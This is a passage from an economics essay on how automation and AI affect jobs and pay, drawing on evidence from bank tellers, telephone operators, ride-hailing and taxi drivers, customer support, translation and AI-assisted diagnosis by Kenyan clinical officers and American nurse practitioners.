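Cheaper branches may not fully explain the expansion. SMU's *How Mobile Tech Infrastructure Has Forever Changed Competition in Banking* (2025) notes that deregulation in the 1980s and 1990s let banks cross state lines, so they might have opened some of the branches anyway. Teller employment also grew much more slowly than American employment overall.

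The growth later reversed. There were about 600,000 tellers in 2010, according to the University of Michigan, although that count may not be strictly comparable with later ones. Official data reposted by CareerPlanner show 502,700 in 2016, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 339,200 in 2025. The Bureau had projected a loss of 41,700 teller jobs over the ten years from 2016, but about four times as many disappeared in the first nine.

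The Bureau links the decline to online banking, especially the option to deposit a cheque by phone, which gives customers fewer reasons to visit a branch. The timing fits this explanation. According to SMU, only the biggest banks had mobile apps in 2010, but about 80% of banks offered them by 2019. The Richmond Fed (2025) reports that branch closures spiked, especially at large banks, as mobile and online banking spread.

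Phones were probably not the only cause. *The Decline of Bank Branching*, which covers 2001 to 2023, found that closures were more common where customers were quick to move their money for a better interest rate. Deposits from such customers are less profitable for a bank. The same customers also used digital banking more, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *There's no such thing as pro-worker AI* that a technology's effect on workers depends on the economy rather than on the technology. Teller employment held up after the introduction of the cash machine, which was designed to do a teller's work, but fell after that of the smartphone, which was not. This contrast slightly overstates the difference between the two technologies, because a customer who photographs a cheque with a phone to deposit it is doing part of the teller's job.

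The formula could have helped predict the effect of cash machines but not of phones, because it assumes that a technology lowers a product's price without changing how much people want it. Phones gave people a substitute for the branch, so they wanted fewer visits at any price. Occupations have often shrunk this way. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Others, such as telegraph operator, disappeared because people stopped wanting the service.

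### When customers have enough

Fertiliser raises a farm's output without taking over any of the farmer's tasks, so it is augmentation in the production meaning. But Tadepalli points out that it reduces the demand for farm labour, because people hardly eat more when food gets cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand for food were 0.1, doubling output per worker would cut farm employment by 46%.

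In nineteenth-century America, farming and cotton manufacturing both became much more productive, but farming's share of employment fell while cotton's rose. Bessen cites estimates that labour productivity in corn, oats and wheat grew by 2.3 to 2.6% a year in the second half of the century. Productivity in cotton textiles grew even faster, at 3% a year. Output per worker in cotton rose nearly thirtyfold over the century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed over three times as much labour. Population growth explains part of that increase, but it also raised demand for food, so it doesn't explain why the two industries differed.

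The textile boom did not last. Makers of broadwoven cloth employed more than 300,000 American production workers in 1958 and only 16,000 in 2011. The number of production workers in steelmaking fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000. Foreign competition caused some of these losses, but Bessen attributes most of the decline in manufacturing jobs since the 1950s to technology and changing demand.

He attributes both the boom and the decline to people valuing some uses of a product more than others. They will pay a high price for their first set of clothes, but buy cloth for curtains only if it is cheap. Suppose customers have 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, worth $1, $2 and so on up to $100. They buy a yard for every use that is worth more than the price. Labour is the only cost, and the labour needed to make a yard halves with each row of the table.

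| Price of a yard | Yards sold | Employment (start = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| $80 | 20 | 100 |
| $40 | 60 | 150 |
| $20 | 80 | 100 |
| $10 | 90 | 56 |

At first, cloth is too expensive for most uses, so people buy much more of it when the price per yard falls. By the last row, customers already have cloth for nearly everything they want. The technology improves at the same rate throughout, but employment rises and then falls.

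Bessen estimated the elasticity of demand for three American products near the start and end of this process.

| Product | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

He calls these estimates very rough. They also assume that the values of different uses are distributed in a way that makes elasticity always fall as the price falls, so they can't prove that it fell. The model's fit to employment data is better evidence. In all three industries, it tracks employment closely for most of the period, apart from events such as the Great Depression and the later rise in imports.

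### What about software?

AI has made software much cheaper to write, but there is no reliable estimate of how much more software people will buy as a result. This is hard to estimate partly because many companies write programs for their own use, so there is no price to observe.

Bessen expects demand to be elastic where a technology meets large needs that people could not previously afford to satisfy. Some software fits that description. A small shop that tracks its stock in a spreadsheet might pay for a custom program if the price fell by 90%. But a company with a working payroll system doesn't need a second one, even at the lower price.

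Earlier computer technology gives some reason for optimism. Bessen cites a few studies that found employment rose modestly after firms adopted it, and notes that the number of paralegals grew as lawyers began to use software that searches legal documents. However, he limits his forecasts to ten or twenty years, partly because rapid cost cuts could satisfy demand in today's markets, as they once did for cloth.

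Programmers could lose jobs even if demand for software is elastic. Suppose writing code makes up 30% of the cost of software, and the rest pays the people who design, test and sell it. If AI halves the labour needed for coding and itself costs almost nothing, the price of software falls by only 15%. The table is based on the assumption that everyone earns the same wage and nobody changes occupation.

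| Elasticity of demand for software | Programmers | Other workers | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −46% | +8% | −8% |
| 1 | −41% | +18% | No change |
| 1.5 | −36% | +28% | +8% |

The industry grows if the elasticity is above one, but the number of programmers falls unless it is above about 4.3. Designers and salespeople, like the nurses in the diagnosis example, gain from the automation of somebody else's work. Programmers would lose less if they could move into design, or if their jobs already included it.

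### Losing an occupation without losing employment

Jobs can also appear in other industries. In the first table, an elasticity of 0.5 means that customers spend 29% less on the product, which leaves them more money for other things. If labour is also the only cost of those things, and wages are the same, the extra spending creates exactly as many jobs as the industry lost. With an elasticity of 1.5, customers spend 41% more on the product and have less to spend elsewhere, so other industries lose jobs. In this simple economy, the elasticity affects which industries people work in, but not the total number of jobs.

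Real workers may lack the skills for the new jobs, or live too far from them. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, studied what happened to American telephone operators, who connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. In the late 1910s AT&T, which ran most of the US network, began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. By 1940, 60% of its telephones had dials.

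| | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators in the telephone industry | 73,030 | 134,630 | 182,040 | 152,700 |
| Operators in other industries | 2,400 | 5,740 | 22,830 | 41,170 |

The national totals do not show most of the effect, because the network was growing and other firms were hiring operators for their own switchboards. Feigenbaum and Gross therefore compared cities that switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939. They focused on white, American-born women aged 16 to 25, the group AT&T mainly hired. When a city switched, the number of these women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

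To find out what happened to the existing operators, the researchers traced about 27,000 of them from one census to the next, using family trees from a genealogy website because many women had changed their names when they married. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Those who still had jobs were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

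Young women who reached working age after the switch did better. Their employment rate hardly changed, because more of them became typists and secretaries or took restaurant jobs. Those aged 16 to 20 were more likely to work in restaurants, which paid less than the telephone company.

The finding that employment held steady is uncertain, because the margin of error is larger than the number of jobs lost. The estimated change is close to zero, give or take about 0.8 percentage points, and the lost operator jobs had employed only about 0.7% of young women. The growth in other occupations is more convincing, since it made up for most of the lost jobs. Feigenbaum and Gross also found no sign that wages had fallen, though they could not rule out a change of 10%.

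Cheaper telephone calls can't explain the new jobs, because AT&T usually raised its prices after switching to the new equipment, citing its cost when asking regulators for permission. The researchers argue that employers found new uses for workers whom the telephone company no longer hired. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came from local industries that had not previously employed such workers. One new job title of the period was "medical stenographer", someone who took notes for a doctor.

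They regard this as evidence that automation can lead firms to create new tasks. This uses "new" a little loosely, because taking notes for a doctor requires much the same skill as taking notes for a lawyer. Young women's employment also did fall after the switch in the cities where the Great Depression was most severe.

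## Have less skilled workers gained when machines took over a scarce skill?

Agrawal and colleagues argue that lacking any of these skills keeps people out of better work: diagnosis, finding the way around a city, knowing the answer to a customer's technical question, and translating. If a machine takes over one of them, people who lack it should gain. AT&T's switches, by contrast, replaced a skill that had not been keeping other people out of better work.

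Less skilled workers could gain in output, jobs or pay, and one gain doesn't guarantee another. For example, a new job that pays no better than the old one adds to the employment count but doesn't make the worker much richer.

| Case | Scarce skill | Remaining task | Who lost | Who gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing | Finding the way | Driving | Many taxi drivers, in pay | People with a car, in jobs |
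| Taxis in Yokohama | Predicting where passengers are | Driving | No clear losers | Weaker drivers, in output and probably pay |
| Customer support | Knowing the answer | Explaining it | The best agents, slightly, in quality | Novices, in output |
| Selling abroad | Translating | Selling | Translators, in work and pay | Online sellers, in sales |

### Finding the way around London

Since 1865, London taxi drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets, known as the Knowledge. Most study for three or four years. A phone now finds the best route for free, and companies such as Uber combine digital maps with an app that sends drivers to passengers. In the two-task model, navigation corresponds to the doctor's task of diagnosis, and driving to the nurse's task of care.

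Private hire drivers, including Uber's, take pre-booked passengers and don't need the Knowledge. The table shows how many drivers of each kind held a licence. The figures come from Transport for London's *Taxi driver figures* (2025) and two reports on the trade site TaxiPoint, *IS THERE LIGHT AT THE END OF THE TUNNEL?* (2026) and *TfL grants 701 new private hire driver licences in a SINGLE WEEK* (2026).

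| | March 2020 | January 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drivers | 22,409 | 16,919 | 15,938 (May) |
| Private hire drivers | 111,590 | 107,884 | 111,263 (July) |

London now has seven private hire drivers for every taxi driver. But since 2020 the number of taxi drivers has fallen by 29%, while the number of private hire drivers has barely changed. The decline in taxi drivers began before the pandemic and sped up during it.

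The gain in jobs is much clearer in the United States. In *Driving the Gig Economy*, Abraham, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2024) used tax records to count self-employed taxi, limousine and ride-hailing drivers. The number more than tripled between 2013 and 2016, and by 2019 it was over six times the 2013 level.

Phone navigation only partly explains the growth in the number of drivers. It became free in 2009, but the number of drivers didn't rise sharply until 2013, when ride-hailing was spreading. Ride-hailing companies also found passengers for their drivers, and in most places they avoided the limits that many large cities put on the number of taxis. So perhaps those limits, rather than a lack of skill, had kept the new drivers out.

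The tax records suggest that permits were not the main obstacle. In cities that did not limit taxis, the rate at which people became drivers rose by about 65% of its average level in each of the first few years after Uber arrived. In cities that limited taxis, it rose by 78%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The figure for New York was 53%, but the city was a special case because it required ride-hailing drivers to take a 24-hour course and pass an exam.

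### What happened to drivers' pay?

Uber reached American cities in different years, so economists can compare pay in cities that already had it with pay in cities that did not. Berger, Chen and Frey (2018), in *Drivers of disruption?*, used survey data to make this comparison and found that existing taxi drivers' earnings fell by about 10% relative to those of taxi drivers in cities without Uber. Their earnings also fell relative to those of local bus and truck drivers, whom Uber did not affect. The researchers found no significant effect on how much taxi drivers worked.

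Abraham and colleagues doubt these estimates because the survey doesn't show who was driving before Uber came. In part of their 2017 draft, Berger and colleagues studied only drivers who earn a wage, which leaves out Uber's drivers. But in 2010 the taxi and limousine industry had only about 42,000 wage-earning drivers, compared with 163,000 self-employed ones.

Using the tax records, Abraham and colleagues followed people who had been self-employed drivers in both 2009 and 2010, and split them into those who earned more and less than $12,000 a year from driving. Four years after Uber entered a city without taxi limits, the lower earners were 6.6 percentage points more likely to leave the industry in a given year, and those who stayed earned about $600 a year less than they otherwise would have. The higher earners were no more likely to leave, but earned about $1,200 a year less, a loss of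 almost 7%.

In most cities with taxi limits, lower earners lost nothing and higher earners lost only about a third as much as elsewhere. In New York, drivers' earnings rose slightly. This is surprising because drivers protected by a limit should have had more to lose. One possible explanation is that many of them rented their permits, so the permits' owners bore part of the loss.

The losses might have been larger if drivers had not worked harder. Abraham and colleagues roughly estimated drivers' mileage from their tax-deductible expenses, and found an increase of about 80 miles a week in cities without limits. Pay per mile may therefore have fallen by more than the 7% annual loss.

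The newcomers' pay is harder to judge. After expenses, people who started driving in 2011 earned an average of $7,190 from it that year, while those who started in 2016 earned $2,110. By 2016 three-quarters of new drivers also had a wage job during the year, up from about half in 2013, so many were probably driving fewer hours, and hourly pay need not have fallen by the same 70%. The tax allowance for mileage was also generous, so drivers may have kept more than they reported.

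Some people clearly valued the option of driving for Uber. Workers who had lost a job in a large layoff seldom became taxi drivers, but they became much more likely to drive for a living after Uber arrived. They gained a quick way to earn something, even if the pay was low.

Nurses can earn more in the two-task model because employers run short of them. A ride-hailing company is much less likely to run short of drivers, since nearly anyone with a car can join. If drivers' pay rises above what people can earn elsewhere, more people start driving and pay falls again. Automating a scarce skill therefore does little to raise pay for the remaining task if the supply of workers for it is almost unlimited.

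### Finding passengers in Yokohama

Ride-hailing changed too many things at once to show the effect of replacing a single skill. AI Navi, an AI system for taxi drivers in Yokohama, Japan, is a cleaner test because it did not change fares or licences. It predicts where passengers will be and suggests a route to drivers of empty taxis. In *AI, Skill, and Productivity*, Kanazawa, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2022) studied 62,309 searches for passengers by 520 drivers during a free trial in December 2019, when Japan did not permit services like Uber.

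Drivers used the AI in only 5% of searches. They tended to turn it on when passengers were scarce, so the average search took 15.6 minutes with the AI and 11.7 without it. To correct for this, the researchers compared searches by the same driver and adjusted for the district, date and hour.

After this correction, the AI shortened searches by 5% on average. It shortened them by 7% for drivers who had been slower to find passengers in the previous two months, and hardly at all for the faster ones. The gap between the two groups narrowed by about 14%.

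Searching takes up about 58% of these drivers' working time, so a driver who cuts search time by 7% can make about 4% more trips in a shift. Drivers usually keep 45 to 60% of their fares, so shorter searches should also raise their pay.

But the AI does not increase the number of passengers. If every taxi in Yokohama used it, drivers would often race one another to the same corner, and the average driver might earn little more than before. Weaker drivers could still gain at the expense of stronger ones.

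### When the car drives itself

Navigation apps left driving as the main task for a person, and robotaxis now do that too. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

Most of the evidence on how robotaxis affect human drivers comes from Gridwise, a company that collects data on drivers' trips and earnings. The Rideshare Guy, a trade newsletter, used early Gridwise data to report that hourly pay had fallen by 3.8 to 6.9% in a year in four cities with robotaxis but risen by 1% in markets without them. Gridwise Analytics (2026) found that in the last quarter of 2025, drivers in five robotaxi cities made 5.3% fewer trips per hour than a year earlier, compared with 2.6% fewer nationwide.

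Newer figures are mixed. Gridwise's *Robotaxis are active in more cities than ever*, which covers the two years to mid-2026, reports that San Francisco drivers' quarterly earnings rose 16%. The median fare there stayed at $16.95, while the ride-hailing platform's median fee fell from $3.10 to $1.64 a trip. Tidmarsh (2026) reports in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* that Los Angeles drivers have worked less and earned less overall since Waymo arrived.

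Gridwise warns that it cannot separate the effect of robotaxis from other changes in these cities. Platforms may have cut their fees to keep drivers and passengers from leaving. If so, competition between companies could benefit some drivers for a while, even though one of the companies is automating their work.

Drivers in Atlanta have told their union that they get fewer fares and wait longer between them since Waymo launched in June 2025. The union wants the city to charge 50 cents to $1 per robotaxi ride and spend the money on training and grants for displaced drivers (Axios, *Atlanta rideshare drivers push back against robotaxis*, 2026). Some former Lyft drivers now clean and service Waymo's cars (Landymore, *Former Lyft Drivers Now Doing Menial Tasks for Their Waymo Overlords*, 2026). Robotaxis created that work, but it requires no scarce expertise.

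### Do novices in customer support earn more?

The best-known evidence that AI helps weaker workers comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 agents who answered technical questions for a software company. The conversations were fairly complicated and averaged over 30 minutes. An AI system suggested replies in real time, which the agents could use or ignore.

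The company introduced the system gradually, so the researchers could compare agents who already had it with agents who did not. With the AI, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved by about 30%. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

Agrawal and colleagues treat finding the right answer as the scarce skill and communicating it politely as the remaining task. The AI had learned from past conversations what successful agents say, so novices could give answers that the best agents already knew and that would otherwise have taken novices months to learn.

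This is a gain in output, and the study did not measure whether novices' pay rose. An agent on an hourly wage earns the same for resolving four problems as for resolving three, unless the company shares the gain or another employer offers more. Another employer might not, because the novice can't take the company's AI to the next job. Novices would have a better case for a raise if they learned the answers by using the system. The researchers found some evidence of such learning, since agents who had used the AI continued to work faster when it was out of service.

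Pay could become more equal without anyone getting a raise, because a company that once paid extra for five years' experience has less reason to do so if a newcomer using AI is nearly as good.

The number of jobs depends on demand. If agents resolve 15% more problems per hour, the company needs 13% fewer hours for the same number of problems. Customers contact support when they have a problem, so faster service is unlikely to bring in enough extra questions to offset this. Some of the novices whose output rose might therefore lose their jobs.

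### Sellers and translators

Machine translation benefited people who had never worked as translators. It took over the scarce skill, translating, and left them the task of selling. Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu reported in 2019 that American exports through eBay to Spanish-speaking Latin America rose by 17.5% when the site began translating listings automatically for buyers there.

The sellers gained revenue, which is a closer measure of pay than an agent's output per hour, but the study doesn't show how much of it they kept as profit. Their gain also didn't necessarily come at translators' expense. Someone selling a $20 phone case would not have paid a professional to translate the listing, so most of these translations would probably not have existed without the machine.

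Some translators have lost paid work to AI. In their review of research on AI and jobs, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that demand on online freelance markets fell by 20 to 50% for skills that AI can replace, such as writing and translation. When the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members in early 2024, 36% of the translators who replied said they had lost work to generative AI, and 43% said it had reduced their income. Translators who had lost work may have been more likely to reply, so these shares could be too high.

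Writing follows the same pattern as translation. Agrawal and colleagues describe a British landscaper who struggles to write. His mentor used OpenAI's technology to turn a garbled note into a polite email telling a customer that the landscaper would start on Monday.

The landscaper may have a better chance of a lasting gain than the ride-hailing driver. AI helps him win customers without giving many other people the skill to build a garden, whereas maps removed one of the few barriers to a job that most adults could already do. The eBay sellers are probably somewhere in between, because anyone can list a phone case but not everyone can find a cheap supplier.

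### When stronger workers gain more

In some studies, AI has widened the gap between workers instead. In an experiment that began in 2023, Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave randomly chosen small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser that ran on GPT-4 and answered their questions over WhatsApp. The adviser had no clear effect on average. But owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment improved their results by about 15%, while the others did about 8% worse.

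The two groups had asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they followed and how they carried them out. A list of ten ideas might include both cutting prices and finding a cheaper supplier, and the AI could not identify which suited a particular shop.

Research on software developers found a similar result. In *Science* in 2026, Simone Daniotti and colleagues used a program that detects AI-written code to study about 160,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The least experienced developers used AI for 37% of their code and the most experienced for 27%, but only experienced developers became measurably more productive. The data end in 2024, when programmers mostly used AI to write short pieces of code. Today's systems can complete whole projects, so the difference in productivity gains may have changed.

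The type of task explains part of the disagreement. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues rated the tasks in published experiments by how much knowledge they need, how clear the goal is, how much they depend on other tasks, and how much context they require. They called a task complex if it scored high on at least three of the four. Novices tended to gain more from AI on simple tasks, but results for complex tasks were mixed. More than 70% of the experiments used simple tasks, so an average across all of them would probably exaggerate how much AI narrows the gap between novices and experienced workers at work.

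Complexity matters because it makes a bad answer harder to recognise. A taxi driver who follows a poor suggestion finds out within minutes that the street is empty, and a support agent soon hears that the customer's software still doesn't work. But a shopkeeper who cuts prices on bad advice may not discover the mistake for months, and a programmer may not notice a flaw until the program fails.

A small model shows how this can reverse the result. Suppose AI gives the right answer a fraction *p* of the time. The user catches a fraction *d* of its errors, and then finds the right answer without help a fraction *s* of the time. If the user never rejects a correct answer, the chance of ending up with the right one is

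*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d* × *s*

Suppose the novice accepts everything (*d* = 0) and the expert catches 90% of errors (*d* = 0.9). The table shows how often each is right alone and with AI.

| Problem | AI is right | Novice | Expert | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 80% | 50% → 80% | 90% → 96% | 40 points → 16 points |
| Unfamiliar | 30% | 40% → 30% | 60% → 68% | 20 points → 38 points |

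On the familiar problem, AI supplies what the novice lacks, and the gap between novice and expert narrows, as it did in customer support. On the unfamiliar problem, the novice would do better without AI, while the expert can pick out its good answers, as the more successful Kenyan owners seem to have done. Users take the same care in both rows, so only the difficulty of the problem and how often the AI is right differ.

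Better AI should therefore help novices with more kinds of work. If it were right 95% of the time on the unfamiliar problem, the novice would also reach 95% and the expert 98%. But the novice in this example accepts whatever the AI suggests, so they add nothing to its accuracy. An employer would have reason to pay them only for what they do with the answer, such as calming an angry customer.

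## Have nurses taken over diagnosis with the help of AI?

A nurse who has a correct diagnosis still has to care for the patient, whereas a support agent who only passes on an AI's answer adds little to it. Agrawal and colleagues therefore thought nurses could benefit from diagnostic AI. They argued that nurses' careers, and possibly their pay, would improve if nurses could perform AI-assisted diagnosis. Whether they can do so depends on how accurate the AI is, how well people with less training use it, and what the law and insurers allow. So far, the best evidence comes from clinicians who were diagnosing patients before they had AI.

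### How well can AI diagnose?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a test of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. MAI-DxO starts with very little information and chooses what to ask, which tests to order and when to revise its diagnosis, whereas most medical AI receives a patient's symptoms and test results all at once. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system does this by simulating a panel of clinical experts who work on the case together.

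Microsoft AI announced the results in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The scores below come from EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with textbooks and online references, 22% without |
| More typical emergency department cases | 80% | 47% |

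The physicians were generalists working alone. In practice, they would refer many of the hard cases to a specialist. The emergency cases better indicate whether a nurse with AI could replace a generalist, and the gap there is smaller but still large.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. A second AI model held the case file and answered questions about the patient. If someone ordered a test that the file didn't mention, this model made up a plausible result. The physicians used the same text chat and spent about 12 minutes on each case.

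None of the patients in the hard cases was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so the researchers could not measure false alarms, which matter a great deal in an ordinary clinic. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 patients have a serious illness and the AI flags 8 of them. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 990, it raises about 50 false alarms, and about six out of seven warnings are wrong. Somebody with diagnostic skill then has to work out which patients are really ill.

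The simulation also supplied the findings of any physical examination, but in a clinic a person has to obtain them. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinician in Nairobi who heard a whoosh through her stethoscope while examining a baby. The AI tool that double-checks her work could not listen to the baby's heart itself, but she credits it with helping her recognise a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

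### Kenyan clinical officers with an AI adviser

That clinician is a clinical officer, a role similar to an American nurse practitioner. Clinical officers train for three years and then complete a one-year supervised internship. They provide much of Kenya's primary care because doctors are scarce. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

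She works for Penda Health, which runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The tool checks the patient's electronic record while the clinician fills it in, and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must read a red warning before continuing, but makes all the decisions.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared visits to clinicians who had the tool with visits to clinicians who did not, covering 39,849 visits in total. Independent physicians then looked for errors in records of visits. The error rates in the table are approximate and are based on the reductions reported in the paper.

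| Type of error | Visits with an error, without AI | Visits with an error, with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 36% | 32% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 55% | 48% | 13% |

AI helped, but clinicians who had it still made a diagnostic error in more than a quarter of visits. They also seem to have learned from it, since the share of visits in which their first entries triggered a red warning fell from 45% to 35% during the study. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI or Penda, so an independent test was important.

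*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in the same clinics, with some of the same Penda staff among the researchers. Between April and July 2025, they randomly gave the tool to 52 clinical officers and withheld it from 51 others. Together, the two groups saw 9,691 patients. The main outcome was whether a patient's treatment failed within 14 days.

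Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. These rates are hard to compare directly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%. But the margin of error runs from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, so the trial does not show that patients were better off with AI.

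Experts who reviewed 2,000 of the visits rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans more highly. The odds that a recorded diagnosis was appropriate were 74% higher with AI. For example, if 70% of diagnoses were appropriate without AI, about 80% would be with it.

*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026), from NIHR Birmingham BRC, a British research centre involved in the trial, describes this as better decision-making. That may be right, but the experts judged written records, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller ones, so some of the improvement could be in the notes rather than the care. The trial found no clear improvement in antibiotic use or in the diagnosis of high blood pressure, and clinicians with AI identified slightly fewer patients as being at risk of diabetes.

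At least two things might explain why better diagnoses did not produce visibly healthier patients. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, which left little room for improvement. The clinicians also rejected much good advice. Experts examined 1,000 red warnings and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in another 57%. The experts thought 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified.

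A newer model would probably give better advice, but clinicians would still have to follow it. The AI cost about four cents per patient, so price was not the obstacle. In the two-task model, an AI that cheap would let both nurses and doctors earn up to 1.4, more than the best-paid doctors earned before. That result requires the AI to do the whole diagnosis. At Penda, clinicians still made the diagnosis and the AI checked it, and the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without the AI.

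Both studies compared clinical officers with other clinical officers. They show that AI can improve the records of people with less training than a doctor, but they do not show whether such people are as good as a doctor when they use AI. AI also did not give the clinical officers a new task, since they were already diagnosing patients on their own.

### How nurses took over diagnosis without AI

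Autor uses American nurse practitioners to show that people other than doctors can take on expert medical work. Nurse practitioners are registered nurses with an additional master's degree who can diagnose illnesses, interpret tests and prescribe drugs, work that only doctors used to do. The occupation dates from the 1960s, when a group of doctors and nurses saw that primary care doctors were becoming scarce and that nurses' skills were going to waste.

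They had to create training programmes and a certification system, and then persuade states to change the law despite opposition from the American Medical Association, the doctors' main lobby group. Electronic records later helped by giving nurse practitioners more complete information about their patients and making it easier to consult colleagues. Autor thinks AI could extend the range of their work further by supporting their judgment.

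But he doesn't expect AI to let untrained people do the same. He compares AI to a video on replacing a fuse box, which is useful to someone who knows how to handle high-voltage wiring and dangerous to someone who doesn't. An experienced medical worker might learn to use an unfamiliar catheter with an AI's guidance, because they would know what to do if something went wrong.

Nurse practitioners got better work by learning to diagnose, whereas the nurses in the two-task model gain because a machine makes that skill unnecessary. If AI did make it unnecessary, nurse practitioners could lose some of their extra pay over other nurses, just as doctors would. The largest gains would go to the far more numerous registered nurses who can't diagnose now.

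Nurse practitioners' results without AI indicate how much room there is for AI to improve them. In *The Productivity of Professions* (2022), David Chan and Yiqun Chen compared nurse practitioners with physicians in the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which treats US military veterans. Whether a patient saw a nurse practitioner or a physician depended partly on who was on duty, so the comparison was closer to an experiment than most.

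Patients who saw a nurse practitioner stayed 11% longer in the department and had 20% more preventable hospital admissions over the next 30 days. But the two groups' performance overlapped a lot, and a randomly chosen nurse practitioner would do better than a randomly chosen physician 38% of the time. Repeating the comparison with nurse practitioners who use AI would test the 2023 argument much more directly than the Kenyan trial did.

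### Who is allowed to diagnose?

In the United States, state law determines each profession's scope of practice, meaning the work its members may do. In about half of the states, nurse practitioners, who are registered nurses with further qualifications, can diagnose and prescribe without a doctor's involvement. In the others, they need a doctor to supervise them or sign an agreement with them. The rules therefore let nurse practitioners use AI to do their existing work better, but other registered nurses generally can't make a medical diagnosis, however good their software is.

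American doctors have defeated one attempt to have nurses apply an algorithm to medical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence, the Evolution of the Health Care Value Chain* (Dranove and Garthwaite, 2024) describes how insurers once used outside companies to decide whether a patient's hospital treatment was justified. At Interqual, one of the largest, an employee, typically a nurse, entered the patient's details, and a program determined whether the case met the criteria. If it didn't, Interqual would not authorise payment.

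Doctors objected that the program didn't account for things they knew about the patient, such as how the person sounded or whether anyone could help at home. The reviews also took up their time. In a survey in the late 1990s, 60% of doctors reported serious problems with outside reviews and limits on their decisions. Many states passed laws that made insurers subject to malpractice rules, and researchers found no consistent savings. By the early 2000s, insurers had stopped threatening to withhold payment from doctors who ignored the guidelines.

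AI can take far more of a patient's circumstances into account than those programs could, which weakens the doctors' original objection. Responsibility for mistakes is fairly clear at Penda, where the clinician makes the final decision. But if a nurse without diagnostic training relied on an AI's answer, a court might blame the nurse, the clinic or the developer. Dranove and Garthwaite see this uncertainty as a barrier to adoption, and they add that AI's success may depend on the cooperation of the doctors whose position it threatens.

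### Who would receive the money?

Even if the law changed, the way insurers pay for care could keep the gains from reaching nurses. Medicare assigns points to every medical service and pays a set dollar amount per point. Most private insurers base their fees on the same scale. If a visit is worth three points at $35 each, the fee is $105, whether the diagnosis takes the doctor fifteen minutes or, with AI, five.

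In an ordinary market, the fee for diagnosis would fall as diagnosis became easier. Dranove and Garthwaite expect the fixed fee scale to slow that fall, so doctors could keep earning a premium for a skill that is no longer scarce.

Medicare usually pays 85% of the doctor's fee when a nurse practitioner provides the same service. Suppose the doctor's fee is $100, and a visit costs the clinic $60 in pay for a doctor or $35 for a nurse practitioner. The clinic keeps $40 of the $100 fee if a doctor sees the patient, and $50 of the $85 fee if a nurse practitioner does. An AI that made nurse practitioners as accurate as doctors would give the clinic a good reason to hire more nurse practitioners. The extra $10 would initially go to the clinic, and nurse practitioners would receive part of it only if clinics had to compete for them.

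Dranove and Garthwaite doubt that nurse practitioners would keep much of the financial gain from using AI to diagnose. They point out that it is easier to become a nurse practitioner than a doctor, so new entrants could hold down pay, as in ride-hailing. But the training takes nurses years, so those already qualified might earn more until enough competitors arrived.

### Which doctors have most to lose?

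The effect on doctors should vary by specialty, because their tasks differ. Dranove and Garthwaite think pathologists, who examine tissue samples, and radiologists have much to worry about. In one study of more than 400 operations, AI cut the time to analyse a tissue sample from 40 minutes to 3, with no loss of accuracy. The surgeon has to wait for the result, so faster analysis helps the hospital, but it also threatens the pathologist.

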